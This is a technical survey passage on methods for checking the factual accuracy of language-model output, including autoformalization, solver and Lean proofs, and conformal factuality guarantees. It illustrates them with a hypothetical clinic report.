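Researchers have no formal meaning to compare a translation against, so they look for indirect signs of error. The simplest test is whether the formula runs and gives the expected verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak this test is. If a translator writes m < 12 instead of m > 12 in the leave rule, the rule gives leave to newcomers. But some values satisfy each version, so the solver reports "satisfiable" for both, and checking only the verdict does not catch the error.

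Singh and colleagues collected 950 model translations of 197 problems that already had reference formulas. They used a solver to show that 260 translations gave the same verdict as the reference formulas but were not equivalent to them. They then fine-tuned a language model to recognize such cases from the problem and the translation alone. The model scored an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five translations and 0.5 for the solver's verdict. On a separate set of 488 translations, a method that turns the formula back into English scored 0.578.

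Their detector learned to predict agreement with a reference formula, which is not quite the same as predicting what a sentence means. On a set of disputed cases, the researchers asked a panel of language models which translations matched the intended meaning. The detector predicted the panel's majority view with an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.778 for an ordinary language-model judge.

Differences between translations can also reveal an ambiguous sentence. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. For 12 of them, the solver found that the formulas were not all equivalent. In one example, the translations differed on whether a temperature range included its endpoints, 33°C and 40°C. The solver identified these values, and the model rewrote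 the requirement to specify whether they were included. After rewriting, the translations of each of the 12 requirements agreed. The model could still have wrongly included or excluded the endpoints, so the system gives the new wording to a person to review.

Hall and Eiers also translated their formulas into English and back into logic, and all 64 came back equivalent to the originals. I don't think this shows much about whether the original formulas were correct. If the first translation reversed an inequality, an accurate English description would repeat the error, and so would the new formula. The two formulas would then match despite both being wrong. This may be why translating back into English did little better than chance in Singh and colleagues' test.

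### Errors that every translation shares

Repeated translation catches mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If one model out of three drops a condition, reverses a comparison or translates a vague word differently, the solver will detect the difference, but it won't detect a mistake that all three models make. Amazon's system approves text only when the three translations agree, so they agreed in each of the ten wrong approvals in its benchmark.

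Translating the answer more times also can't fix errors in the policy's rules, because every translation uses the same variables and the solver tests them all against the same rules. In the airline study, one extracted rule denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, with no exception for passengers whom the airline refused to board. Another rule gave those passengers a refund, so the system detected a contradiction. If extraction had missed the exception entirely, the system would have found no contradiction.

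*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a vote chooses the wrong formula. The task is to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. Of one model's 30 attempts at a formula, five were correct. Eight others won the vote because they formed the largest group, but they all contained the same mistake, which allowed −1 as an answer for every list.

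They address this by having the model express the task in two formal languages. They begin with ten ordinary attempts to formalize it, cut the resulting formulas into pieces, and use the pieces as the vocabulary of two new languages. A solver chooses the cuts so that the same formula has a different structure in each language, which stops the model from repeating itself with other symbols. The model then writes ten formulas in each language, and the system accepts a formula only if it is equivalent to one from the other language.

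The researchers tested this on two sets of programming tasks, with GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash. They counted a formula as correct if it allowed the right outputs and ruled out those of faulty programs. Depending on the model and the tasks, between 50% and 81% of the accepted formulas were correct, compared with 28% to 70% for voting. But the method accepted a formula for far fewer tasks, 30% in one set and 9% in the other, compared with 73% and 49% for voting.

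Comparing formulas across two languages made shared errors less common but did not eliminate them. On the first set of tasks, two wrong formulas had the same error 25.2% of the time when they were in the same language and 21.9% when they were in different languages. On the second set, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%. The formulas in both languages came from the same ten attempts, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong formula, none of those attempts had been correct.

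### Translations that err on the safe side

An inexact translation can still be safe to use, depending on the formula's role. According to Acar and Goldweber, a formula that someone will enforce should be at least as strong as the original sentence, so that whatever satisfies the formula also satisfies the sentence. If someone will rely on the formula instead, it should be no stronger than the sentence, so that it adds no assumptions.

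Their work concerns security rules for cloud systems, but the same idea applies to checking a text. Let D be what the documents mean and D′ the formula for it. Let C be what the claim means and C′ its formula. The documents support the claim if every step in this chain holds:

**D ⇒ D′ ⇒ C′ ⇒ C**

The solver proves only the middle step, that D′ implies C′. In the outer steps, D′ can be weaker than the documents it translates, and C′ can be stronger than the claim. These errors make the checker reject some supported claims, but they never make it approve an unsupported one. For example, "The clinic enrolled 120 patients" can safely be translated as "at least 120" when it appears in the records, but not when it is the claim, because proving that at least 120 patients enrolled does not prove that exactly 120 did.

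Acar and Goldweber's method starts with several candidate translations of a rule, which a solver arranges from strongest to weakest in an entailment graph. To find a formula that is safe to enforce, the method starts at the strong end. Before it moves from a formula u to a weaker formula v, a language model judges whether all the cases that v allows and u does not (v ∧ ¬u) satisfy the original rule. If they do, the method moves to v. Otherwise it stays at u.

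They prove that the result is safe if the starting formula is strong enough and the model never wrongly approves a step. If the model wrongly refuses one, the chosen formula is stricter than necessary but still safe. The guarantee holds even if no candidate is an exact translation. A poor set of candidates might contain no safe formula, in which case the method should report that it found none.

Voting and the entailment graph lead to different translations of a rule that all methods in an Amazon web service should have logging enabled. Four of ten candidate translations meant "if there are any methods, they all have logging", which a service with no methods satisfies automatically. Three meant "there is at least one method, and all of them have logging". A vote selects the first, weaker formula, but AWS treats a service without logging as a violation. The entailment graph led to the second,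 stronger formula.

The researchers tested 64 such rules. For 44, all the candidates were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert judged each method's choice:

| Method | Safe | Unsafe | Rejected every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Vote for the largest group | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| A language model picks the most consistent candidate | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| The same questions about whole formulas, without the graph | 9 | 5 | 6 |

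The last row suggests that the graph helps because each question concerns only the difference between two formulas. In a larger test of 152 statements, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged, so there may be more. They could check 23 of the model's approvals of individual steps with a solver, and 22 were right. The theorem requires every approval to be right, and the model's reliability is again a measured frequency. The safety figures also cover only the 20 rules on which candidates disagreed, so they don't show how often all the candidates shared a mistake.

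### Mathematics as the most favorable case

Mathematics is easier to translate into logic than any other kind of writing, because its terms have exact definitions and large libraries of formal definitions already exist. Ranta (2026) reports in *Symbolic Informalization* that models have translated entire mathematics books into formal proofs that a proof assistant has checked. However, he warns that the formal theorem may differ from the one in the text, and that no automatic method can compare them because ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition.

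A proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. For example, if a model accidentally gives a theorem two contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them and the proof is easy. Formal conventions can also differ from textbook ones. Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so a formal statement with a fraction may include a case that a textbook would exclude.

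Ranta instead translates in the opposite direction, using fixed rules rather than a language model. His program, Informath, turns formal statements into ordinary sentences. One example is the theorem that ab + bc is even for every integer b whenever a and c are odd integers. A mathematician can compare such a sentence with the intended theorem without reading code. The comparison still depends on the definitions, since the sentence would contain the word "odd" even if someone had defined the formal term incorrectly.

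In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of generated mathematics, some with Lean proofs. When a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a reader can have Lean's kernel check the proof instead of following every step. The reader still needs to check that the formal theorem and its definitions match the theorem in the manuscript. The Lean proof also does not cover the surrounding prose, so a claim that the result is new or a description of earlier work could still be fabricated.

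Comparing a theorem with its formal version can still save a lot of work, because a two-line theorem may have a hundred-page proof. The five claims in the clinic's report, however, have almost no reasoning behind them, so comparing each claim with its formula would take nearly as much work as checking it directly against the records.

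## Text built only from looked-up values

Checking finished sentences is hard partly because a language model can write anything. A system can instead limit what goes into the text, and the oldest way to do this is with templates. A programmer writes "The clinic enrolled [number] patients in [year]", and a program fills the gaps from a database. The program can't invent a number, and the claims are already listed because each comes from a known template. Someone still has to check that each template matches its database query, but only once, not for every sentence generated from it.

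Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (2023) that carefully designed templates can give strict guarantees against hallucination. But templates take a lot of manual work, suit only one subject and can sound robotic. Newer systems let a language model do more of the writing but lose part of the guarantee.

Several of these systems borrow from proof-carrying code, a computer security method that George Necula described in 1997 for running programs from an untrusted author. The author sends a program with a proof that it obeys a safety rule, such as never reading another program's memory. The receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. This check is mechanical even when the proof was difficult to find, so the receiver doesn't need to trust the author. In the systems below, the language model takes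 the place of the untrusted author.

### References in place of words

SymGen, a system that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues built, gives a model a table of data and prompts it to write references to cells instead of their values. For the clinic, the model might write "The clinic enrolled {enrollment_2024} patients", and a program would replace the reference with 120. A reference can include arithmetic, so the program can also subtract the 2023 figure and insert 18. Readers can hover over a value to see which cell it came from.

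Because the program copies each value exactly, the model can't misquote a cell. It can still choose the wrong cell, such as the figure for 2023, and MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* warns that a person checking the text might not notice. To measure how often the model chooses wrongly, three of the researchers labeled the references in summaries of 20 basketball games. The references were correct 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. A simple program that searched the text for matching values and linked them to cells was right only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because many cells in a basketball table contain the same number.

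Even at these low error rates, if errors were independent, a text with 40 references would contain at least one wrong reference about 9% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 18% with GPT-4.

The researchers also asked 60 people to compare summaries with the data. Some summaries contained a planted error, a value within two units of the right one. People who could see the references decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident in their answers, but they were no more likely to identify the errors.

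SymGen doesn't restrict the rest of the text. The model can write a number directly instead of using a reference, or put a correct value into a false sentence, such as "Enrollment fell to 120". Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a reference may be wrong.

### Numbers with a verification mark

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) addresses the problem of models writing numbers without a reference. Solatorio demonstrates the protocol on World Bank economic statistics, but it can use any structured source, such as a clinical system or a financial database. Each retrieved figure has an identifier, along with its subject, date, value and unit. The model must write the number inside a tag that contains the identifier. The display software compares the number with the record and adds a verification mark only if they match. A number without a tag gets no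 mark, and one that fails the comparison gets a warning. The model can't fake a mark by typing a check mark, because the display software decides where marks go.

Each application has its own rule for what counts as a match. The rule can require exact equality or allow rounding, a change of scale such as thousands, or a small difference if the text includes a word like "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gives economic growth in the Philippines for 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, which triggered a warning because the application required exact equality. A policy that allows rounding would have accepted it. However, Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If an application allowed rounding to whole numbers, it would accept 6.4% for a recorded value of 5.7%, since both round to 6.

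Solatorio proves that every marked number matches some record under the chosen policy, and that a number without a valid identifier never gets a mark. Both theorems follow almost immediately from how the software works, and neither covers the sentence around the number. In "Inflation in the Philippines was 5.7%", the number would get a mark if it had the identifier for economic growth, because the software doesn't compare the word "inflation" with the record. The model also writes the number itself, so a guess that happens to match the record gets a mark. SymGen avoids lucky guesses by copying the value from the table.

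The protocol doesn't yet cover calculated values such as "18 more than in 2023". It also depends on the model to tag its numbers. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models did this reasonably often, but he gives no figures.

*TRACER* (2026) describes exact matching for words instead of numbers. Every sentence must come with a passage that matches, character for character, text in the output of a search or another tool. A program can easily confirm the match, but a match doesn't establish that the passage supports the sentence.

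### Answers with a formal proof

The strictest of these designs is EG-VAR, which Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, built on the proof assistant Lean. EG-VAR answers questions about tables. It labels an answer VERIFIED only if Lean accepts a derivation of the answer from logged look-ups, and otherwise it abstains. The system has four layers:

1. Ordinary Python code looks up cells, filters rows and calculates totals. It logs every query and result. Ren calls the results "attested", but this means only that the code recorded them. It does not involve special hardware or a cryptographic signature.
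2. A set of rules for each table, called lifts, connects the contents of cells to facts about the world. For example, a lift might state that the "name" column identifies the crater described in each row.
3. Lean's kernel checks the proof.
4. A language model chooses the queries, proposes an answer and writes the proof.

One of Ren's examples is the question "Which crater has the largest diameter?" The formal goal is to supply a name and a diameter, and a proof that the crater of that name has the largest diameter. The model queries the table for the row with the largest value in the diameter column, and the Python code returns a diameter of 78 km and the name Cleopatra. A lift then allows the step from "the row with the largest diameter has the name Cleopatra" to "Cleopatra has the largest diameter". The model writes a proof that uses this lift, and Lean accepts it. If the model had proposed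 a different crater, it could not have completed the proof. If the table had no suitable lift, the system would have abstained.

Ren trusts Lean, the Python code, the lifts and a fixed library of definitions. The language model is untrusted in every role, including when it translates the question into a formal goal. It can't add axioms to the proof, so it can't simply assume the answer it wants. Ren proves two theorems about the system:

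- No unsupported VERIFIED outputs: if EG-VAR labels an answer VERIFIED and the proof uses only permitted assumptions, every table result in the proof comes from a logged look-up. Every other assumption comes from EG-VAR's library, Lean's standard axioms or the lifts for that table.
- No deductive errors: every step in an accepted proof is valid in Lean, given those assumptions.

The theorem about deductive errors mostly restates what Lean does. The theorem about unsupported outputs depends on the Python code, because Lean has no access to the table and accepts each look-up result that the code writes into the proof file as an axiom. If the code wrote a wrong number, the proof could still succeed. Ren argues that the code adds these axioms only after a successful look-up, but he bases this on inspecting the source code, not on a machine-checked proof. One of his example proofs also uses a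 Lean command, native_decide, that runs compiled code, so Lean's compiler must be trusted too. Koomullil doesn't use that command in his proofs.

The theorems don't cover three kinds of error. The formal goal may not match the question, a lift may misinterpret the table, or the table may contain corrupt data that the code's basic checks don't detect. In any of these cases, the system can label a wrong answer VERIFIED without violating either theorem.

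### What the lifts assume

The lifts contain much of what a skeptical reader would want to examine. To conclude that a crater is the largest because its row has the largest diameter, the system must assume that the table includes every relevant crater. A lift for counts similarly assumes that the table lists everything the question asks about. This is the completeness premise from "What records can and cannot settle", stated as an axiom. One table of country populations has 63 lifts, so a reader could easily overlook a doubtful one.

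Ren describes the lifts as "audited", but language models did most of the auditing. A version of Claude Sonnet drafted them, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean confirmed that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring problems but did not edit individual entries. The trusted base therefore includes two language models' judgments about what each table means.

### Tests on real and altered tables

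Ren's main test used 120 questions from TableBench, a public set of questions about tables. Language models had selected these questions as unambiguous. All four methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Correct answers, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 (89.2%) |
| All look-up tools | 113 (94.2%) |
| Only the tools selected for that table | 114 (95.0%) |
| EG-VAR | 120 (100%) |

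In the comparison between 114 and 120, both methods used the same model and tools, but EG-VAR had the advantage of a formal goal for each question, which the same language-model process had written in advance. One of the six questions that separated the methods was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The model without a formal goal gave a time of day, 08:36. The expected answer was 27 November 1954, and the formal goal had already specified a date. The goal made the difference in this case, not the proof, and the question was ambiguous despite the selection. On the other five questions, the model without a formal goal made mistakes such as averaging the wrong rows, which gave 6.29 million viewers for a television season instead of 8.45 million.

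Ren also describes a question from this test on which EG-VAR abstained because a lift was missing, while the ordinary model answered correctly. He doesn't explain how this fits with a score of 120 out of 120.

In another test, Ren altered one or two cells in each table to see whether models follow a table that contradicts what they learned in training. In an extreme example, he changed the population of Egypt to 12 and left Yemen's at about 25 million. Sonnet looked up both figures and then answered that Egypt had the larger population. Adding "According to the table below" to the question did not change its answer. Other changes were small enough to be plausible, such as lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 meters so that Monte Rosa was higher.

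| Answers that followed the table, of 20 | Sonnet 4.6, extreme changes | Sonnet 4.6, small changes | Haiku 4.5, extreme changes | Haiku 4.5, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 16 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| Same tools as EG-VAR | 16 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| EG-VAR | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With the tools but no proof system, Haiku, the weaker model, followed the table every time. Before the test, Ren had predicted that Sonnet would ignore the table in at least three of five subject areas even with tools. When the changes were extreme, Sonnet with tools ignored the table only for country populations. Ren then designed the set with small changes, where Sonnet with tools ignored the table in two areas. Each set is small, with two questions about each of ten altered pairs. Even if the 20 questions were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

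In this test, EG-VAR's answer about Egypt and Yemen was VERIFIED but false, because Egypt actually has more people than Yemen. Sonnet answered correctly, though the table didn't support its answer. A system that has to report what the records contain should give EG-VAR's answer, but a reader who takes VERIFIED to mean "true" would be misled.

### When a model writes the formal goals

In ordinary use, nobody has written a formal goal before someone asks a question, so Ren repeated the 120-question test with the language model writing the goals, and the lifts stayed the same.

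| Outcome | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 101 | 105 |
| Different answer, from another defensible reading | 5 | 5 |
| Different answer, because of a fault in the benchmark | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer, from a wrong formal goal | 4 (3.3%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| Abstained after Lean rejected the proofs | 3 | 6 |
| Model gave up | 5 | 0 |

The answers from wrong formal goals carried the VERIFIED label because Lean had accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement in each case. Sonnet's four errors were about 3.6% of the answers that the system labeled VERIFIED. Ren describes the remaining failures as auditable rather than silent. An auditor could find them by comparing the formal goal with the question, but a user would see the same label on right and wrong answers.

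One question asked for the difference in total goals between a football league's top-scoring forward and its top-scoring midfielder. The model used the column for league goals instead of total goals and answered 6 instead of 7. The ordinary model had also answered 6 in the earlier test, but this time the wrong answer came with a proof. Another question asked for an average for mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The model's notes included a condition on the country, but its formula left the condition out, so the average also included mountains in other countries. A program could catch that mismatch by comparing the notes with the formula, and Ren lists this as future work.

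The lower error rate for Opus, 1.7%, is weak evidence because Ren ran Opus only on the nine questions for which Sonnet had written a wrong goal or given up. The rate is correct only if Opus would have made no errors on the other 111.

EG-VAR is a promising design, but the evidence for it comes from a workshop paper by a single author. All the tests used single tables, and 88% of the questions in the main test needed only one look-up. Those questions had also been selected for clarity, so the error rate for ordinary questions could be much higher.

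### Certificates for text based on documents

Koomullil applies the same approach to a wider range of material, including answers based on documents. He works for Ascendr, Inc., and the test results here are his own. His design draws a trust boundary between learned models and Lean. The models split answers, compare claims with documents and estimate confidence. Lean takes their judgments as inputs and checks only the calculations that follow. Each certificate lists the judgments it depends on.

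Five of these named assumptions remain unproved permanently:

- The paraphrases that the system uses to test its search really have the same meaning, and the altered versions really have a different one.
- The model judges correctly whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim.
- The list of claims preserves the meaning of the original answer.
- The confidence assigned to each reasoning step is not too high.
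- Repeated samples from the model are independent.

Koomullil specifies what evidence an operator should keep for each assumption and how often to renew it. For example, the operator should retest the judgments about support every month and whenever the documents or the judging model change. He considers a system without that evidence unauditable, even if every proof passes.

The certificate for document-based answers gives each claim one of the four values described earlier (supported, refuted, both or neither) and a weight for its importance. Let W⁺ be the supported share of the total weight, W⁻ the refuted share and W± the share with evidence on both sides. The system releases an answer only if both of these conditions hold:

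**W⁺ ≥ θₑ and W⁻ + W± ≤ θᵣ**

The operator chooses the thresholds θₑ and θᵣ. Lean proves that every released answer meets the limit on refuted and conflicting claims. The proof is short because the certificate defines "released" by these conditions. If the judging model misses a contradiction, W⁻ will be too low, but the proof will still be valid.

Koomullil tested this certificate on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require information from more than one Wikipedia article. The certificate caught all the contradictions he planted in the material, but it also blocked 6.4% of the cases it should have passed. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of those cases to catch every contradiction.

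This is a good result for contradictions, but an invented claim often contradicts nothing in the documents. The system can release such a claim if enough of the answer is supported. The contradictions were also artificial, and natural ones may be harder to recognize. Koomullil reports that all six of his registered hypotheses passed, but he had rewritten two of them after earlier runs.

Another of his tests shows that a complete proof can guarantee little when the specification is incomplete. He wrote conditions for safe file operations and used Lean to block any action by a software agent that violated them. These proofs depend on no axioms. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions he planted and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The other third of the unsafe actions got past the system because his conditions did not cover them.

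### The clinic report

Suppose the clinic uses a system that logs its look-ups, requires a Lean proof for each claim and writes sentences from approved templates. The table compares how this system and the weaker designs would treat the model's five claims.

| Claim | SymGen | Proof-Carrying Numbers | Proof from look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 patients in 2024 | value copied from the table | marked | passes |
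| 18 more than in 2023 | value calculated from two cells | no mark | passes |
| No serious reactions | unchecked | no mark | passes only with an added assumption |
| The director's remark | unchecked | no mark | withheld |
| The referral rule as the cause | unchecked | no mark | withheld |

The enrollment figure needs one look-up. The comparison needs two, plus a Lean check that 120 − 102 = 18. Both also need a lift stating that the enrollment table counts the clinic's patients.

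The claim about reactions also requires the reaction table to be complete. If someone adds a lift that states this as a premise, the claim gets the same label as the enrollment figure, although it depends on a much stronger assumption.

The director's remark doesn't appear in the records. If the clinic added a transcript of the interview, an exact match like the one in *TRACER* could confirm that the transcript contains the quoted words. The clinic would still have to assume that the transcript is accurate.

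Looked-up values don't establish what caused a change. The records might show that the referral rule took effect in January 2024, before enrollment rose, but proving that it caused the rise would require an inference rule that infers causation from timing alone. Nobody should approve such an inference rule, since many things happen before enrollment rises without causing it.

Without the added assumption about reactions, the system would write: "The clinic enrolled 120 patients in 2024, 18 more than in 2023. The clinic's table lists no serious reactions among these patients." This text matches the records but leaves out the explanation, which may be what the reader most wanted.

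### The price of restricting the text

Such a system can produce only statements that its rules and templates can express. This limit matters little for a weather bulletin or a statistical release, where most of the content is numbers, but much more for a medical opinion or a news analysis, where the reader mainly wants explanations and judgments.

To add a new kind of statement, someone has to write a lift for it and check that the lift is correct. Ren expects less of this work to be needed as people ask many questions about the same table, because the lifts are reusable. His test doesn't measure this, since each of its 120 questions came from a different table. He also hopes that publishers will eventually supply formal descriptions with their data, which would move the work to the people who understand the data best.

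Abstention is another drawback. When Sonnet wrote the formal goals, EG-VAR gave no answer to eight of the 120 questions, although all of them were answerable. One of these required adding three kinds of medal over four months, and Sonnet failed to produce a formal goal for it. In open-ended use, many more questions would fall outside the lifts.

Dropping individual claims avoids rejecting a whole answer, but the rest may no longer make sense. When some claims fail, Koomullil's system releases the set of passing claims with the greatest total weight. He illustrates this with a medical answer that contains a diagnosis, a drug, a dose frequency, an allergy check and a follow-up schedule. The documents contradict the allergy check and don't support the schedule, so the system drops both. It also drops the drug, because the rules require a successful allergy check before recommending one. The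 remaining text gives the diagnosis and a dose frequency but doesn't name the drug.

Some systems, such as EG-VAR, return only a name or a number. To make the output more readable, developers may let a language model write freely around the checked values. If the model then writes "Thanks to a new referral rule, the clinic enrolled 120 patients", the proof covers the number but not the explanation. Marking the number as verified may even make the explanation more believable. Solatorio warns that users could mistake his marks for a guarantee of the whole answer. He did not test this, but the extra confidence of SymGen's users suggests that the risk is real.

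Developers could let the model choose only the order of the approved sentences and the words that connect them. But even a connecting word can add a claim. Suppose the records show that the clinic introduced a referral rule and that it enrolled 120 patients. Joining these facts with "so" adds the claim that the rule caused the enrollments.

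## Guarantees with a stated error rate

A reader who wants explanations as well as numbers may prefer a text that is occasionally wrong to one that omits most of the answer. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can provide a proof that errors will be rare. It uses labeled examples to set a cutoff so that a system fails on new cases no more often than a chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to generated text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Their method drops the least trustworthy claims from each answer so that the chance of any unsupported claim remaining is at most α, a rate the user chooses.

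### Finding the cutoff

1. A model answers n questions, and a program splits each answer into claims.
2. People label every claim as supported or unsupported.
3. A program scores every claim, with higher scores for claims that seem more reliable. The score can come from an entailment judge, from the model's stated confidence, or from how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same question again.
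4. For each answer, the program records its threshold V, the highest score of any unsupported claim. Every claim that scores above V is supported. If the answer has no unsupported claims, V is minus infinity.
5. The program sorts the n thresholds and uses the k-th smallest as the cutoff, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
6. For a new answer, which has no labels, the program keeps only the claims that score above the cutoff.

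Suppose the clinic has 99 earlier reports with labeled claims. With α = 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest threshold. With α = 1%, it is the 99th, which is the highest. Any lower α requires a 100th threshold, which does not exist, so the cutoff is infinite and the program drops every claim.

The five claims in the new report have these invented scores: 0.97 for the 120 patients, 0.93 for the increase of 18, 0.81 for the referral rule, 0.66 for the absence of reactions and 0.35 for the director's remark. The cutoffs in the table are also invented.

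| Permitted error rate | Cutoff | Value | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80th smallest threshold | 0.74 | 120 patients, 18 more, the referral rule |
| 10% | 90th smallest | 0.88 | 120 patients, 18 more |
| 1% | 99th smallest | 0.95 | 120 patients |
| 0.5% | 100th smallest, which does not exist | infinite | none |

The records do not support the claim about the referral rule, so at 20% this report is one of the permitted failures.

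### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the 99 labeled reports and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Reports drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that no two thresholds are equal.

The new report has a threshold too, although nobody knows it without labels. If someone sorted all 100 thresholds, the new one would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. In that case, at most 89 of the other thresholds are below it, so it is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99. No unsupported claim in the new report scores above the cutoff, and none survives. In general:

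**P(no unsupported claim survives) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α**

The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how the program scores claims. Even random scores would give a valid guarantee, but unsupported claims would often score highly, and the resulting cutoff would remove nearly everything. If a judge makes the same mistakes as the model, the guarantee still holds as long as the labels are right, but more content is removed. The guarantee also covers the whole answer, so it holds even if errors cluster, which was a problem for the calculation based on an error rate per claim.

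### Why zero errors leaves an empty answer

If the error rate α is zero, k equals n + 1, but there are only n thresholds, however many examples are labeled. The lowest error rate that n labeled examples can support is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999 of them.

Even the highest of the clinic's 99 thresholds, which removes every unsupported claim from all 99 reports, can't guarantee zero errors, because the new report has a 1 in 100 chance of needing a higher one. A finite set of examples can't rule out an unsupported claim that scores higher than any seen so far. A theorem about the system could rule one out, as EG-VAR's theorems do for lookups that its Python code never made.

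### How much of the answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets: biography requests from FActScore, Google queries from Natural Questions, and competition problems from MATH. They labeled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels. Their most successful score counted how often a claim agreed with five other answers to the same prompt.

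| Task | Answers with no unsupported claim, before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Google queries | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

The filter removes much more from some answers than from others. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date and place of birth and his award nominations but kept the account of his career. It removed everything from a biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the reader was told to try a search engine instead. In a mathematics problem, GPT-4 had miscalculated one of three terms in a sum. The filter removed that step and the final answer, leaving a correct but unfinished solution.

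GPT-4 then rewrote the surviving claims as prose, with instructions not to add anything. The guarantee covers that prose only if GPT-4 added nothing. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) criticizes this kind of repair because it brings back the risk of fabricated claims. The paper proposes calibrating the distribution from which the model samples its answers instead of cutting claims afterwards.

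### An average over questions

A guarantee of 90% is an average over all the questions people ask. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard. If the filtered answers are free of unsupported claims 99% of the time on easy questions and 54% of the time on hard ones, the overall rate is:

**0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%**

The system meets its guarantee even though someone who asks only hard questions gets an answer with an unsupported claim nearly half the time. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès found this pattern in biographies in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), where filtered answers were substantially less reliable for people who were probably underrepresented in the model's training data.

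The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group of questions separately. That requires enough labeled examples in every group, so the clinic would need 99 hard reports to support a 1% error rate on hard reports. Cherian and colleagues use a form of regression that fits one cutoff rule to all the examples and still provides guarantees within each listed group, such as a medical specialty. Liu and Wu (2024) also developed guarantees for groups. These methods cover only the listed groups. A guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, unless the system removes nearly everything.

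Cherian and colleagues also let the promised probability that an answer contains no false claims vary between questions. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a short answer with several claims when asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee required removing almost all of the answer, but a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. The method chooses the probability for each answer with the aim of keeping at least 70% of the claims. It is calibrated so that, for example, among answers with a stated probability of 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% contain no false claims. On medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%. A patient would know how far to trust each answer, but a 63% guarantee allows a 37% chance of at least one false claim about a vaccine.

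Using better scores can preserve more text without lowering the guarantee. With the guarantee level fixed at 90%, Cherian and colleagues kept 39% of claims by learning the best combination of four scores, compared with 24% using Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score alone.

### Reasoning steps and omissions

Filtering claims one at a time can also remove a step that later steps of an argument depend on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) more strictly requires each step to be deducible from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it.

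Their system asks GPT-4o to draw a graph of which steps depend on which others. It then uses a conformal cutoff to choose only among sets of steps that include everything they depend on. The proof again uses exchangeability, and the guaranteed minimum rate holds even if GPT-4o draws a poor graph. On MATH problems, the system met the stricter standard 90% of the time while keeping close to 80% of the steps. However, only 64% of the error-free outputs at that level contained a correct final answer, so many were sound but incomplete.

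The researchers also gave the filtered solutions back to the model to complete. With the strictest of the three filters they tried, the completed answers were wrong 10% of the time, compared with 28% when the model had no filtered solution to start from. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover these completed answers.

A similar method can limit omissions. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) score each sentence of a document for importance and build a summary from the sentences above a cutoff. They set the cutoff so that, with probability at least 1 − α, the summary contains a chosen share of the sentences that readers would label important. If the readers had labeled patient transfers as important, this would address the misleading clinic report that left them out. A target of zero omissions forces the program to keep the entire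 document, which is the opposite of the effect of a target of zero errors.

### When the questions or the system change

Exchangeability fails if new questions differ from the labeled ones in a way that affects errors, and it can fail if the company changes its model or the program that splits answers into claims. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on systems given reference texts. They set one cutoff using answers from the model under test and another using GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labeled. With the GPT-4 cutoff, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on mathematics. Some scoring methods stayed above the target with one model, but they removed many true claims and were less reliable with other models.

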